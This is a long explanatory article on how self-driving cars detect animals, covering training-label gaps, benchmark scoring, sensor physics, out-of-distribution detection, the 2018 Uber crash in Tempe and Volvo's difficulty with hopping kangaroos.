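In box detection, unlabeled deer usually count as background. During training, software compares the network's boxes with the annotators' boxes and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. If the network draws a box around a deer that no annotator boxed, the software treats the detection as a mistake. After enough corrections, the network learns to ignore deer. This can be worse than having no deer in the data, because a network that had never seen deer might have reacted to one as a large object on the road.

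Engineers can keep a network from learning to treat unlisted objects as background if they know where those objects are. The nuScenes annotators had not marked bicycles in bike racks individually, so a network could have learned that a parked bicycle is background. Caesar and colleagues therefore deleted all the lidar points inside bike racks before training one of their test networks. The same method would work for animals that annotators have boxed but the benchmark leaves out.

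In segmentation data, the deer's pixels may be labeled void. The training software skips void pixels, so it doesn't correct the network's predictions there. On the road, the network still has to assign every pixel a category. A network trained on Cityscapes has 19 categories, and might label a deer as a person, as vegetation, or partly as each. The benchmark also skips void pixels, so these errors don't lower the network's score.

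The deer can also end up in the nearest listed category. Many networks first compute a raw score *z* for each category and then convert the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The probabilities always add up to 100 per cent. If a deer gets raw scores of 2 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for car, the network reports 67 per cent pedestrian, 24 per cent cyclist and 9 per cent car. If all three raw scores were five points lower, the percentages would be exactly the same, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. So 67 per cent means that the deer looks more like a pedestrian than like a cyclist or a car. It does not mean that the deer looks much like a pedestrian. Networks that score each category separately may instead lose the deer because every score is low. Of the two errors, "pedestrian" is usually the safer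 one, because the car will at least try to avoid the deer, though it may predict the wrong movement. (Researchers have developed methods for flagging objects that fit no category.)

Adding a deer category later requires collecting new pictures of deer and finding the deer in the old pictures. Those deer count as background, so they would otherwise train the network to treat deer as background, contradicting the new pictures.

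### How averages hide a failure

Benchmarks usually rank networks by a single number. Suppose a benchmark has ten categories, one of which is animals, and ranks networks by their mean score. Network A has an average precision of 80 per cent on nine categories and 2 per cent on animals, so its mean is (9 × 80 + 2) / 10 = 72.2 per cent. Network B scores 72 per cent on all ten. A ranks above B, although A misses nearly every animal.

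A score that weights categories by frequency hides the failure almost completely. If the test contains 100,000 objects and 100 of them are animals, A scores 0.999 × 80 + 0.001 × 2, or 79.9 per cent. With perfect results on animals, it would score 80.0. Missing nearly all the animals therefore lowers the score by only a tenth of a percentage point, which a developer could easily attribute to chance. If the benchmark drops animals, as nuScenes does, A scores exactly 80 however well it detects them.

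The nuScenes benchmark and Waymo's pixel benchmark both give each scored category equal weight, which helps rare categories, but the weight of any one category is still small. Waymo's *2D Video Panoptic Segmentation* ranks entries by the square root of the product of segmentation quality and tracking quality. Segmentation quality is the mean over the categories, so "ground animal" contributes one twenty-eighth of it, and animals have no tracking labels. If a network that segmented ground animals as well as its average category began to miss all of them, its overall score would fall by about 1.8 per cent of its value, and entrants can gain more by tracking cars slightly better.

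A single score for all animals can also hide a failure to detect small ones. Segmentation benchmarks commonly score a category by dividing the number of correctly labelled pixels by the total of correctly labelled, missed and wrongly labelled pixels. If a nearby cow fills 50,000 pixels and a distant cat fills 500, a network that labels the cow perfectly and misses the cat scores 50,000 / 50,500, or 99 per cent. Cordts and colleagues recognised that this measure favours large objects and added a second score that corrects for size, but the second score covers only people and vehicles.

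Detecting an animal matters more for braking than identifying its species, since a driver would brake for an elk just as for a moose. Singh, Pietrasik and colleagues (2019), in *Animal Detection in Man-made Environments*, wanted to warn bus drivers in Alberta about large animals, so they also scored their detectors with all eight species merged, and mistaking one species for another did not count as an error. This is a sensible way to measure whether the driver gets a warning. But the merged score can hide poor detection of one species if the others are detected well, so a developer would also need the score for each species.

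### Animal pictures from other sources

Developers can also train on images from outside driving data. Gupta, Chand and Kavati (2020), in *Computer Vision based Animal Collision Avoidance Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a network trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, on dashcam videos from YouTube. Its average precision was 79 per cent for cows and 81 per cent for dogs, which suggests that such images can provide much of what a car needs to recognise these animals. However, the test was small, as the researchers acknowledge, and people probably upload clips in which the animal is easy to see. The nine COCO animals they used include zebras and giraffes but not deer.

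Detectors may need training images that show animals against the right backgrounds, as well as images of the right species. Singh and colleagues collected more than 160,000 labelled images, most of them video frames of animals in natural surroundings. They trained detectors on two sets with the same number of video frames per species. Only one set covered nearly all the backgrounds in the test, and detectors trained on the other did far worse. Background mattered much more than variation in the animals' appearance. Because photographs of moose on highways are scarce, the team cut animals out of existing pictures and pasted them into photographs of highways and an airport.

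Newer driving datasets do not necessarily have broader label sets. *Mixed Signals* (2025), which combines lidar data from vehicles and roadside units, sorts road users into pedestrians and types of vehicle. *Solving Scene Understanding for Autonomous Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2025) says that available datasets concentrate on structured roads, and uses India Driving Dataset images from a 2019 competition.

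### What companies train on

Public datasets are only indirect evidence about the cars on the road, because companies mostly keep their own label sets private. Waymo describes its open dataset as "only a fraction" of the data on which its driving system trains. Waymo also said that its software correctly identified the dog that one of its cars killed in San Francisco in 2023. If so, its private label set probably includes dogs, or at least animals, although the bounding-box labels in its open dataset do not. Argo AI and nuTonomy also had annotators mark animals but then left them out of their benchmarks, and other companies may well do the same.

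The public benchmarks probably still affect deployed cars, because companies hire researchers and adopt methods from the field. Detecting cats does not improve a team's score on the nuScenes leaderboard. How much this matters depends on the tests each company runs on its own data. To judge whether a particular robotaxi can recognise a raccoon, an outsider would need to know how many different raccoons its network had trained on and its detection score for raccoons alone.

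## How can a car notice an animal it has no category for?

A car can avoid a raccoon without recognising it as a raccoon. It has to detect that something is there early enough to brake, and then keep track of it. Several methods can do this without a suitable category for the animal. Sensors can detect that something on the road is solid or warm. Software can find parts of an image that look unlike its training data, or compare the image with animal names that engineers add later. All these methods also raise false alarms, and filtering them out usually delays the real alarms too.

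### Detecting something solid

Generic obstacle detection finds solid objects on the road without identifying them. Lidar suits this well because each laser pulse that returns gives the position of one point on a surface. The software works out which points belong to the road and groups the ones above it. A group that rises half a metre above the road counts as an obstacle, whether it is a calf or a cardboard box.

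The animal's size matters a lot. Suppose a lidar sends its pulses 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically. At 50 metres, neighbouring pulses are about 17 cm apart horizontally and 35 cm vertically. The body of a deer standing side-on, 1.2 metres long and half a metre from back to belly, returns about ten points. If the deer turns to face the car, it returns about three. A cat at the same distance returns about two, and so does the side-on deer at 100 metres.

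An animal that is lying down is even harder to notice. Roads have bumps and slopes, so engineers set a minimum height below which the software ignores points. If that minimum is 20 cm, the software may treat a resting duck as part of the road. This is one possible explanation for why Avride's car ran over the duck in Austin.

A lidar's range also depends on the animal's coat, and dark, wet fur shortens it. The light returning from a surface falls with the square of the distance, so if one animal reflects a quarter as much light as another, the lidar can detect it only up to about half as far away.

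The colour of an animal's coat makes little difference to radar, because radio waves pass through dry fur and reflect off the body beneath. Small animals are harder to detect because they reflect less, and the returning signal falls with the fourth power of the distance. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash, from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the range of the car's radar as up to 180 metres. If such a radar can just detect a car at 180 metres, it can detect an animal that reflects a hundredth as much only within about 57 metres. Radar also measures direction coarsely, so it may not separate a motionless animal from a nearby signpost or drain cover. A walking animal is easier to distinguish, because its legs and body move at different speeds and spread the frequency of the echo.

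Two cameras side by side can measure distance without lasers. The software finds the same spot in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is *Z* = *fB*/*d*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the gap between the cameras and *d* the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a gap of 30 cm, an animal 50 metres away shifts by 12 pixels. An error of half a pixel changes the estimated distance by about 2 metres, and at 100 metres the same error changes it by about 8 metres. The software also needs some visible detail to match between the pictures, and an evenly dark coat at night has little.

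The software can combine measurements from all these sensors in an occupancy grid, which divides the space around the car into cells and gives each cell a probability of being occupied. Suppose a cell starts at 1 per cent, and a lidar return from it is 20 times as likely if the cell is occupied as if it is empty. If the returns are independent, one raises the probability to 17 per cent, a second to 80 per cent and a third to 99 per cent. If a cat returns two points per scan from that cell, the probability is therefore only 80 per cent after the first scan and above 99 per cent after the second.

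Some developers train a network to fill in the grid directly from camera images, using lidar measurements as the correct answers. Nobody has to label a deer, because the lidar has already recorded where it stood. But most training scenes still contain no deer, and the network may leave cells empty when they contain a shape that was rare in its training data.

An unfamiliar object takes up very little of a lidar scan. *ReinSeg* (2026), which adds evidence from eight cameras to lidar, used 1,960 scans from a test set called STU. Those scans contained 194 million points within 50 metres, of which 87,499 belonged to anomalous objects. That is an average of about 45 points out of 99,000 per scan. If the software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the ordinary points, it would make about 990 errors per scan, or 22 for every point on an anomalous object.

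### Grey kittens and the dispute over lidar

Elon Musk said Tesla's Austin robotaxis stop at 11 pm because they might run over "grey kittens on grey tarmac", which is a problem of contrast. A camera is a passive sensor (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*), so it depends on the light reflected by the kitten and the road.

Suppose each pixel receives 100 photons from the tarmac or 110 from the kitten during one exposure. Photon counts vary randomly by about the square root of the count, here 10, so the difference in a single pixel is no larger than the noise. If the kitten covers 25 pixels, averaging over them reduces the noise to 2, and the difference of 10 is clear. With a tenth of the light, the difference is 1 photon and the averaged noise is about 0.6, so many patches of empty road would look just as much like a kitten. Doubling the distance also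 makes the kitten harder to detect, because it covers only a quarter as many pixels.

Musk's argument for software working directly from the photon counts has some merit, because processing a picture to look good to people can discard faint differences. But software cannot recover light that never reached the sensor.

Lidar supplies its own light, so the hour and the colour of the road hardly matter. Lambert, who favours lidar, rightly calls low contrast "the textbook weakness of cameras". But lidar gets few points from a small animal. At 25 metres, the lidar described above would get about two from a kitten 25 cm long and 12 cm tall. Waymo's cars carry lidar and have still hit animals at night, though in several of those cases the animal probably ran out too late for any sensor to help.

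Tesla dropped radar in 2021 and has never shipped lidar, according to Popa. Musk now argues that extra sensors reduce safety through "sensor contention", in which the camera and radar disagree and the software may trust the wrong one. Cost used to be another argument against lidar, but Potter cites the carmaker Rivian's figure of "a few hundred dollars" per vehicle, which is small for a robotaxi.

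Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov argues that the safety of camera-only systems "flattens out way too early", meaning that more driving data and training eventually stop improving it. Both men are defending designs their companies have already built, and neither company has published detection rates for animals at night.

Two automatic braking systems in one car can conflict, as they did in Uber's test car. The car was a modified Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. It did so partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and partly because the brakes had no way to prioritise between two sets of commands. After the crash, according to the NTSB, Uber resolved both problems by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo which commands would take priority.

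The case for using several sensors is stronger for unlabelled animals in the dark. Suppose cameras and lidar each miss one animal in ten. If the misses were independent, both sensors would miss the same animal only one time in a hundred. In practice the misses overlap, because a small animal lying on the road is hard for both to detect, so the true figure is between one in a hundred and one in ten. The overlap should be fairly small for the grey kitten, at least at short range, because the camera fails for a reason that does not affect lidar.

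### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records heat radiation, so it needs no light. A deer in a cool meadow stands out even if its coat matches the grass. *Image Processing Algorithms Analysis for Roadside Wild Animal Detection* (Knyva, Gailius and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods for finding animals in thermal pictures from a fixed camera beside a Lithuanian road. The preferred method flags anything that changes between successive pictures. It found 92 per cent of the animals, but it also raised a false alarm for a third of the pictures without animals.

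The researchers accepted these false alarms to miss fewer animals. However, the method's overall accuracy of 87.5 per cent implies that about four-fifths of the test pictures contained an animal. Their camera took about 8,000 pictures a day, nearly all of which would normally be empty. At the same false-alarm rate, the method would raise more than 2,600 false alarms a day.

The method would not transfer directly to a car either, because everything changes between one picture and the next when the car is moving. The researchers also cropped the road out of their pictures because reflections and other warm objects there could cause false detections, but a car has to look at the road. Tarmac can stay warm for hours after a hot day, which reduces the contrast with a warm animal, and a snake or lizard is roughly the same temperature as its surroundings.

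Resolution limits a thermal camera's range. The Lithuanian pictures were 320 pixels wide. If a car's camera spread that many pixels over a 50-degree view, each would cover about 27 cm at 100 metres, and a deer's body would be four or five pixels long. That is enough to register a warm spot but probably not to tell a deer from a person, though the distinction may not matter for braking.

### Scoring how unfamiliar something is

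Out-of-distribution (OOD) scoring starts from the output of an ordinary network. The simplest score uses the softmax probabilities introduced with the training data. If *p*ₖ is the probability of category *k*, the maximum-softmax score is

*S* = 1 − maxₖ *p*ₖ

A high *S* means that no category fits clearly. The energy score also takes into account how large the raw scores are, which softmax discards. For raw scores *z*ₖ it is

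*E* = −*T* log Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ/*T*)

where *T* is a constant that engineers often set to 1. Familiar objects tend to get high raw scores and therefore low (strongly negative) energy. The table continues the earlier example of a network that knows only pedestrians, cyclists and cars.

| Object | Raw scores (pedestrian, cyclist, car) | Highest probability | Maximum-softmax score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
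| Pedestrian in plain view | 10, 4, 1 | 99.7% | 0.003 | −10.0 |
| Pedestrian half hidden by a van | 7, 6, 5 | 67% | 0.33 | −7.4 |
| Deer | 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 0.33 | −2.4 |

The maximum-softmax score cannot separate the deer from the half-hidden pedestrian. The energy score can, and with a threshold of −5 the software flags only the deer. Neither score helps if the network is overconfident and gives the deer raw scores of 10, 4 and 1. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) notes that networks tend to be overconfident about objects they were not trained on.

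In practice, energy's advantage can be small. In *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on about 132,000 wildlife pictures to recognise Africa's "Big Five" (buffalo, elephant, lion, leopard and rhino). They then tested whether the classifiers could reject 5,000 pictures of each of six other species: impala, zebra, cheetah, giraffe, wildebeest and hippo. They chose most of these species because the animals can resemble the Big Five in poor pictures, as a giraffe's pattern can resemble a leopard's.

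The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a random unknown animal gets a more unusual score than a random known one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1. With the best underlying network, the maximum-softmax score reached 0.744 and the energy score reached 0.751. The best result was 0.824, from GROOD, which also uses the network's internal features. GROOD still gives the known animal the more unusual score in more than one in six pairs.

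The researchers also proposed a simple check. For each species, they averaged the internal features of all its pictures. They then found the average closest to a new picture and compared that species with the classifier's answer. If the two disagreed, they treated the animal as unknown. This check did best on one measure of how well the known and unknown groups separate, but its AUROC was only 0.693.

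A network pretrained on ImageNet, a general collection of pictures, beat three networks pretrained on animals and other living things. With SpeciesNet, a network that can name about 2,000 kinds of animal, the energy method scored 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network that can name the most species is not necessarily the best at detecting a new one.

These were wildlife pictures rather than driving scenes. A car's task is easier in one respect, because it does not need to tell a cheetah from a leopard. But Muthivhi and colleagues first used another program, MegaDetector, to find each animal and crop the picture around it, and for a car at night, finding the animal is most of the difficulty.

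### Benchmarks with animals on the road

*Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019) introduced RoadAnomaly, a test set of 60 pictures from the web showing animals, rocks, lost tyres and other objects on or near roads. The paper also proposed a method that redraws a scene from the network's labels and looks for differences from the original. If the network has labelled a cow as vegetation, the redrawn picture has a bush where the cow was.

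Chan and colleagues extended this set into the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark. Its anomaly track, RoadAnomaly21, has 100 pictures from the web, showing 26 types of object that fit none of the 19 scored categories of Cityscapes. Animals are the only anomalies in 59 of them. The obstacle track, RoadObstacle21, has 327 pictures of things on the road ahead, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. The organisers keep the correct answers private, so developers cannot tune their methods to them.

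Both tracks use pixel-level average precision and FPR95, the share of ordinary pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the anomalous ones. In 2021 the maximum-softmax score had an average precision of 28 per cent on RoadAnomaly21, and 25 per cent on the animal pictures alone. Catching 95 per cent of the animal pixels meant wrongly flagging 76 per cent of the ordinary pixels in those pictures, which is too many for the score to be of any use for braking.

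Results have improved greatly since then. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) compares its method with earlier ones. The table gives a selection of the results, with average precision first and FPR95 second, both in per cent.

| Method | Year | RoadAnomaly | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 2021 test | – | 28.0 / 72.0 | 15.7 / 16.6 |
| Maximised entropy | 2021 test | – | 85.5 / 15.0 | 85.1 / 0.8 |
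| UNO | 2024 | 88.5 / 7.4 | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 |
| OoDDINO | 2025 | 87.1 / 4.8 | 85.6 / 7.7 | 94.5 / 0.05 |
| UEM | 2025 | 92.9 / 9.0 | 95.6 / 4.7 | 94.4 / 0.1 |
| PixOOD | 2026 | 96.4 / 4.3 | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 |
| LARAD | 2026 | 94.1 / 4.0 | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.07 |

Much of the early progress came from training on examples of strange objects. The maximised-entropy method trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly across its categories when it sees an object from outside the driving data, and in 2021 it reached 92 per cent on the animal pictures. Many later methods paste such objects into street scenes. Mu and colleagues argue that networks trained this way learn to flag unusual textures but miss familiar things in the wrong place, such as a bin in the middle of the lane. They made more than 6,000 training pictures by moving ordinary background objects onto the road.

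High scores on web pictures do not guarantee good detection from a car. PixOOD has the best average precision on RoadAnomaly but falls to 68.9 per cent on RoadAnomaly21, although the second set was developed from the first. The animals also appear large in these pictures. The average anomalous object in RoadAnomaly21 fills 4.1 per cent of the picture, while a deer 60 metres ahead would fill about 0.05 per cent with a camera whose field of view is 60 by 35 degrees. RoadObstacle21 has more realistic sizes, averaging 0.1 per cent, but apparently no live animals.

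The 2021 methods also perform worse in the dark. Chan and colleagues tested them separately on night pictures, which were left out of the main results. The best average precision was 51 per cent, compared with up to 99 per cent on a gravel road without snow. They warn that the benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment".

*OoDIS* (2024), a newer test set, relabelled existing pictures so that each unknown object counts separately, because tracking requires distinguishing whether a patch of anomalous pixels is one sheep or three. CODA, another collection of unusual road objects, tests whether a system can draw boxes around objects instead of marking their pixels. According to *OoDIS*, about 90 per cent of CODA's labelled objects count as anomalous.

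*Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (2024) describes test sets made by painting artificial objects into real driving pictures. Twelve of the 25 objects are animals, including cats, sheep, llamas and crocodiles, but none are deer, cattle or kangaroos. The researchers also painted in familiar objects such as cars and people. A method that flags those too is probably detecting signs of the editing rather than unfamiliar objects.

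### Searching for animals by name

Open-vocabulary models work without a fixed list of categories. CLIP, the best known, uses one network to turn a picture into a list of numbers and another to do the same for text. Training on captioned pictures adjusts both networks so that each picture's numbers come close to those of its own caption. An engineer can then type "kangaroo" and measure how closely any part of a camera picture matches it. Adding a species takes seconds and needs no new labelled pictures. Related models such as Grounding DINO draw boxes around whatever matches the text.

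This helps with animals that are common on the web but rare in driving data. Somebody still has to think of the name, although a broad term such as "animal" covers many species. The model may also mistake a deer on a warning sign or a dog painted on a van for a real animal. It may miss a kangaroo that is only a dim shape at the edge of the headlights, because few people upload and caption pictures like that.

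Language has so far brought modest gains on the anomaly benchmarks. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) added it to an existing method, Mask2Anomaly. This reduced FPR95 on RoadAnomaly only from 13.2 to 12.9 per cent, though average precision on RoadAnomaly21 rose by 6.4 points. LARAD, which does not use text, has an FPR95 of 4.0 per cent on RoadAnomaly. However, these benchmarks do not measure whether a method can name the object, and the name could help the car predict how the animal will move.

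Large models are also slow. Mu and colleagues criticise methods that pass a picture through several large models in turn, because the delay makes these methods impractical in a car. Developers can still run the models on recorded drives, where the delay doesn't matter, to find animals for annotators to label.

### False alarms and delay

Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and wrongly reports an obstacle in 0.1 per cent of them. An hour has 36,000 frames, so the detector raises 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. If the car meets an animal once in 100 hours, there are 3,600 false alarms for each animal. Braking hard for all of them would endanger the people in the car and behind it.

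Judging by the benchmarks, an error rate of 0.1 per cent per frame is also hard to achieve. LARAD's FPR95 of 0.07 per cent on RoadObstacle21 is a rate per pixel, not per frame. In a picture of two million pixels, 39 per cent of which show clear road (the average for that track), that rate would produce about 550 false pixels. The benchmark's standard procedure discards patches smaller than 50 pixels, so scattered false pixels would do no harm, but 550 could form several false obstacles in a single picture. When errors are counted as patches, the best method of 2021 produced 151 false obstacles in the 327 pictures and missed 136 of the 388 real ones, even by the most lenient standard that Chan and colleagues report.

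The usual way to reduce false alarms is to wait for an obstacle to appear in several frames in a row. But errors tend to persist, because a shadow that causes a false detection in one frame will probably cause another in the next. If errors in different frames were independent, requiring two frames would reduce the false alarms to about one every 28 hours, and requiring three would nearly eliminate them. If instead each false frame has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, the 36 false frames an hour come in about seven runs averaging five frames each.

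| Frames required in a row | Extra delay | Extra distance at 90 km/h | False alarms per hour if errors are independent | False alarms per hour if errors persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 36 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 2.5 m | 0.04 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 5 m | 0.00004 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.9 s | 22.5 m | practically none | 1.0 |

With persistent errors, the car has to wait almost a second to reduce false alarms to one an hour. The delay for a real animal can be much longer, because the detector may miss it in some frames. If it detects a deer in 80 per cent of frames, independently each time, it needs 42 frames on average to get ten detections in a row. That takes more than four seconds, during which a car at 90 km/h travels over 100 metres.

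Engineers can ease the trade-off by accepting an object after, say, seven detections out of ten, or by adding up evidence as an occupancy grid does. They can also require two sensors to agree, because different sensors rarely make the same false alarm. For example, a shadow that looks solid to a camera returns no lidar points. But the car then misses any animal that either sensor misses. Engineers could instead count one strong detection or two weak ones as an obstacle.

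### What happened in Tempe

When a hazard required hard braking, Uber's software suppressed the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard, or until the person behind the wheel took over. Uber told investigators that it had introduced this delay because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. In Tempe, during that second, the car kept driving towards a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle.

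Elaine Herzberg was crossing the road away from any crosswalk when an Uber test car hit her at 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018. According to the NTSB, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. The car needed about 28 metres to stop at the firm braking that Uber's software allowed, so the radar had detected her in plenty of time.

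The software classified her as a vehicle from the radar data. Less than half a second later, it used lidar data to relabel her "other", meaning an unknown object. Over the next four seconds the label changed repeatedly between vehicle, other and bicycle. Each time, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. As a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane, she would presumably continue along that lane. When she was labelled "other", the software predicted that she would stay where she was, because it assigned unknown objects no direction of travel. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path until just over a second before the collision.

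At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated her as a stationary object partly in the lane and planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds it labelled her a bicycle again and predicted that she would be in front of the car, and the one-second suppression began. When it ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision, so by design it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The test operator had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her. Full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have cut that speed to around 20 mph.

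Uber's software already had a category for objects it could not identify, so adding an "unknown" label is not enough to protect animals. A deer could easily alternate between "pedestrian", "bicycle" and "other" as it turns and its outline changes. If the software treats "other" as stationary, it will plan a path around the deer's current position, even when the deer is about to walk into that path.

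Software can track an object without a stable label. It matches each new detection to the known object whose predicted position is closest, then updates that object's speed and direction. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 70 cm in half a second, so even a few lidar readings would have shown something moving towards the car's lane. The software can then use the label to refine its prediction, and it keeps the measured motion if the label changes.

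After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changes. It also removed the one-second suppression and allowed emergency braking even when a collision was unavoidable. When Uber reran the recorded sensor data, the new software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed a car needs only about 9 metres to brake to a stop, so the software can safely wait longer before reacting to a doubtful object than it could on a country road with deer.

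## What changes when a car moves to a region with different animals?

A car's software can assume that animals never behave in a certain way, and this assumption can go unnoticed for years, until the car is driven in a region where they do. Volvo's moose detection, for example, misjudged the distance of kangaroos when they hopped.

### Volvo and the kangaroos

Sweden reports 47,000 collisions with animals a year, including about 20 a day with moose, according to GoAuto's *Volvo readying roo recognition* (2013). The Volvo prototype it described had an infrared camera that could detect an animal up to 30 metres away. A car at highway speed can't stop in that distance, so Volvo aimed to brake to below 80 km/h before the impact, when the airbags would be more likely to protect the occupants. This is feasible, because braking hard from 100 km/h slows a car to about 70 km/h within 30 metres.

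Hakan Abrahamsson, a Volvo manager visiting Adelaide in February 2013, told GoAuto that the system would only need calibration to recognise kangaroos. But CarAdvice's *Volvo Animal Detection*, from about the same time, reports that Martin Magnusson, a senior safety engineer at Volvo, considered kangaroos one of the hardest challenges his team faced. He explained that pedestrians stay on the ground, while the image processing has to allow for an animal that jumps. Volvo's engineers knew about the hopping problem roughly four years before it made headlines.

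Magnusson also said Volvo was teaching the system to recognize particular animals because a car that brakes for anything in its path will brake even for balls and plastic bags. The engineers wanted the system to identify an object before acting on it. This reduces false alarms, but it makes the system depend on which animals the engineers have recorded. Magnusson said they would have to go to Australia to get data on kangaroos.

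Volvo Cars began studying kangaroos in 2015 at Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve, near Canberra, where it said a team was filming their roadside behaviour for a system that combined a radar in the grille with a camera in the windscreen. The company expected kangaroos to be harder for the system to handle than moose, reindeer and cows because they are smaller and move more erratically.

In June 2017 David Pickett, the technical manager of Volvo Australia, told the broadcaster ABC that in tests a kangaroo looked further away when it was in the air and closer when it landed. According to the trade site Just Auto, this happened because the software used the road surface as its reference point. The World Economic Forum reported that after 18 months of study, Volvo still had no reliable way to detect kangaroos on the road.

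### Why a hopping animal looks farther away

Volvo has not published its algorithm, but a common way of measuring distance with a single camera produces the error that Pickett described. The calculation below illustrates that method, which Volvo's software may not use.

Suppose a camera at height *H* looks straight ahead along a flat road. A point on the road at distance *d* appears below the horizon by

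*y* = *fH*/*d*

pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. The nearer the point, the lower it appears in the picture. The software can use this in reverse. It finds the bottom edge of an object, measures *y* and calculates the distance as *fH*/*y*. This works for cars, pedestrians and moose, because they touch the road at their bottom edge.

If an animal's feet are at height *z* above the road, they appear only *f*(*H* − *z*)/*d* pixels below the horizon. The software still assumes that they touch the road, so it calculates

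*d*′ = *dH*/(*H* − *z*)

If the camera is 1.4 metres above the ground and a hopping animal is 30 metres away with its feet 0.6 metres off the ground, the software calculates a distance of 30 × 1.4 / 0.8, or 52.5 metres. The focal length cancels out, so a higher-resolution camera makes the same error. If the feet are only 0.3 metres off the ground, the calculated distance is 38 metres. If they are level with the camera, they appear on the horizon and the calculated distance is infinite.

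The error also distorts the animal's apparent speed. A hop 0.6 metres high lasts about 0.7 seconds. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h is 40 metres from a kangaroo when the animal takes off to cross the road. At the top of the hop, the true distance is 30 metres, but the software estimates 53 metres. When the kangaroo lands, both figures are 21 metres. The estimated distance therefore grows at over 130 km/h and then shrinks at more than 330 km/h. Tracking software that rejects impossible movements might discard these measurements or start a new track, and so lose the animal's motion history.

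The car may also brake late if it overestimates the distance to an animal. At 100 km/h, an animal 30 metres ahead is 1.1 seconds away, so a car that starts emergency braking 1.5 seconds before a collision should already be braking. If it misreads the distance as 53 metres, it calculates that the collision is 1.9 seconds away and does not brake yet.

Gilboy (2017) points out in *Volvo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Understand Kangaroos* that moose stay roughly level with the road, which hid the weakness during testing in Sweden. Animals other than kangaroos could also expose it. A deer leaping over a crash barrier has its feet in the air too, and a cow standing on a bank 60 cm above the road gives the same reading as the kangaroo in mid-hop. An animal in a ditch half a metre below the road would look too close, at 22 metres instead of 30.

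FleetOwner's *Kangaroos, road chaos challenge driverless technology* (2017) reports that Volvo's system also placed the kangaroo too close when it landed. The formula does not predict this error, because it gives the correct distance once the feet touch the road. In the quotation, Pickett says only that the animal looks closer when it lands, as it would after appearing so far away. FleetOwner may have misunderstood him, or the tracking software may have overshot after the animal appeared to rush toward the car.

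Lidar, radar and paired cameras avoid the error because they measure distance without assuming that an object touches the road. A single thermal camera does not measure distance this way. A neural network that estimates distance from single images may make the same mistake, because nearly everything in its training images stands on the ground.

Volvo's system had a radar, so its trouble judging distance is surprising. The software may have needed both sensors to agree. If the radar detected something at 30 metres and the camera placed a kangaroo at 52, the software might treat them as two objects and confirm neither. Recognition may instead have been the greater difficulty. According to Digital Trends, Pickett also said that sitting, standing and moving kangaroos have distinctly different shapes. If a system brakes only for animals it has identified, an accurate radar distance does not help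 when it cannot identify the object.

Nearly all the public evidence comes from Pickett's interview. Volvo has not published how large the errors were, how many kangaroos its cars met or how often the system failed to react, so there is little basis for judging how badly it performed. Later accounts disagree about the cause, and Allianz's *The future is autonomous* attributes the failure to the animals' sudden changes of direction. The kind of system is also unclear, because Just Auto refers to autonomous prototypes, while Volvo's 2015 announcement describes driver assistance that warns an inattentive driver and then brakes. The case is still good evidence that a reasonable assumption can fail in a new region.

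Simon Burton, then director of vehicle systems safety at Bosch, used the kangaroo case in the University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* (2020) to introduce what he calls functional sufficiency. A system that has no hardware faults and meets its specification can still cause serious hazards if the specification does not allow for everything on the road. Checking the car for broken parts would not have revealed that it could not judge a kangaroo's distance.

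### What has happened in Australia since

According to Allianz, Pickett said that Volvo had to solve the problem before it introduced driverless cars in Australia. Volvo appears never to have announced a solution. Its EX90, a large electric car, came to Australia with a lidar, which could have measured a hopping kangaroo's distance correctly. Volvo has since dropped the lidar from the EX90 and ES90 after a dispute with the supplier, and its Australian branch confirmed that future orders will not include it (Smy, in *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes*). Volvo says the cars are no less safe without it. ANCAP's *Volvo EX90* (2025), the car's Australian safety rating, lists emergency braking for other cars and vulnerable road users, among other kinds, but none for animals.

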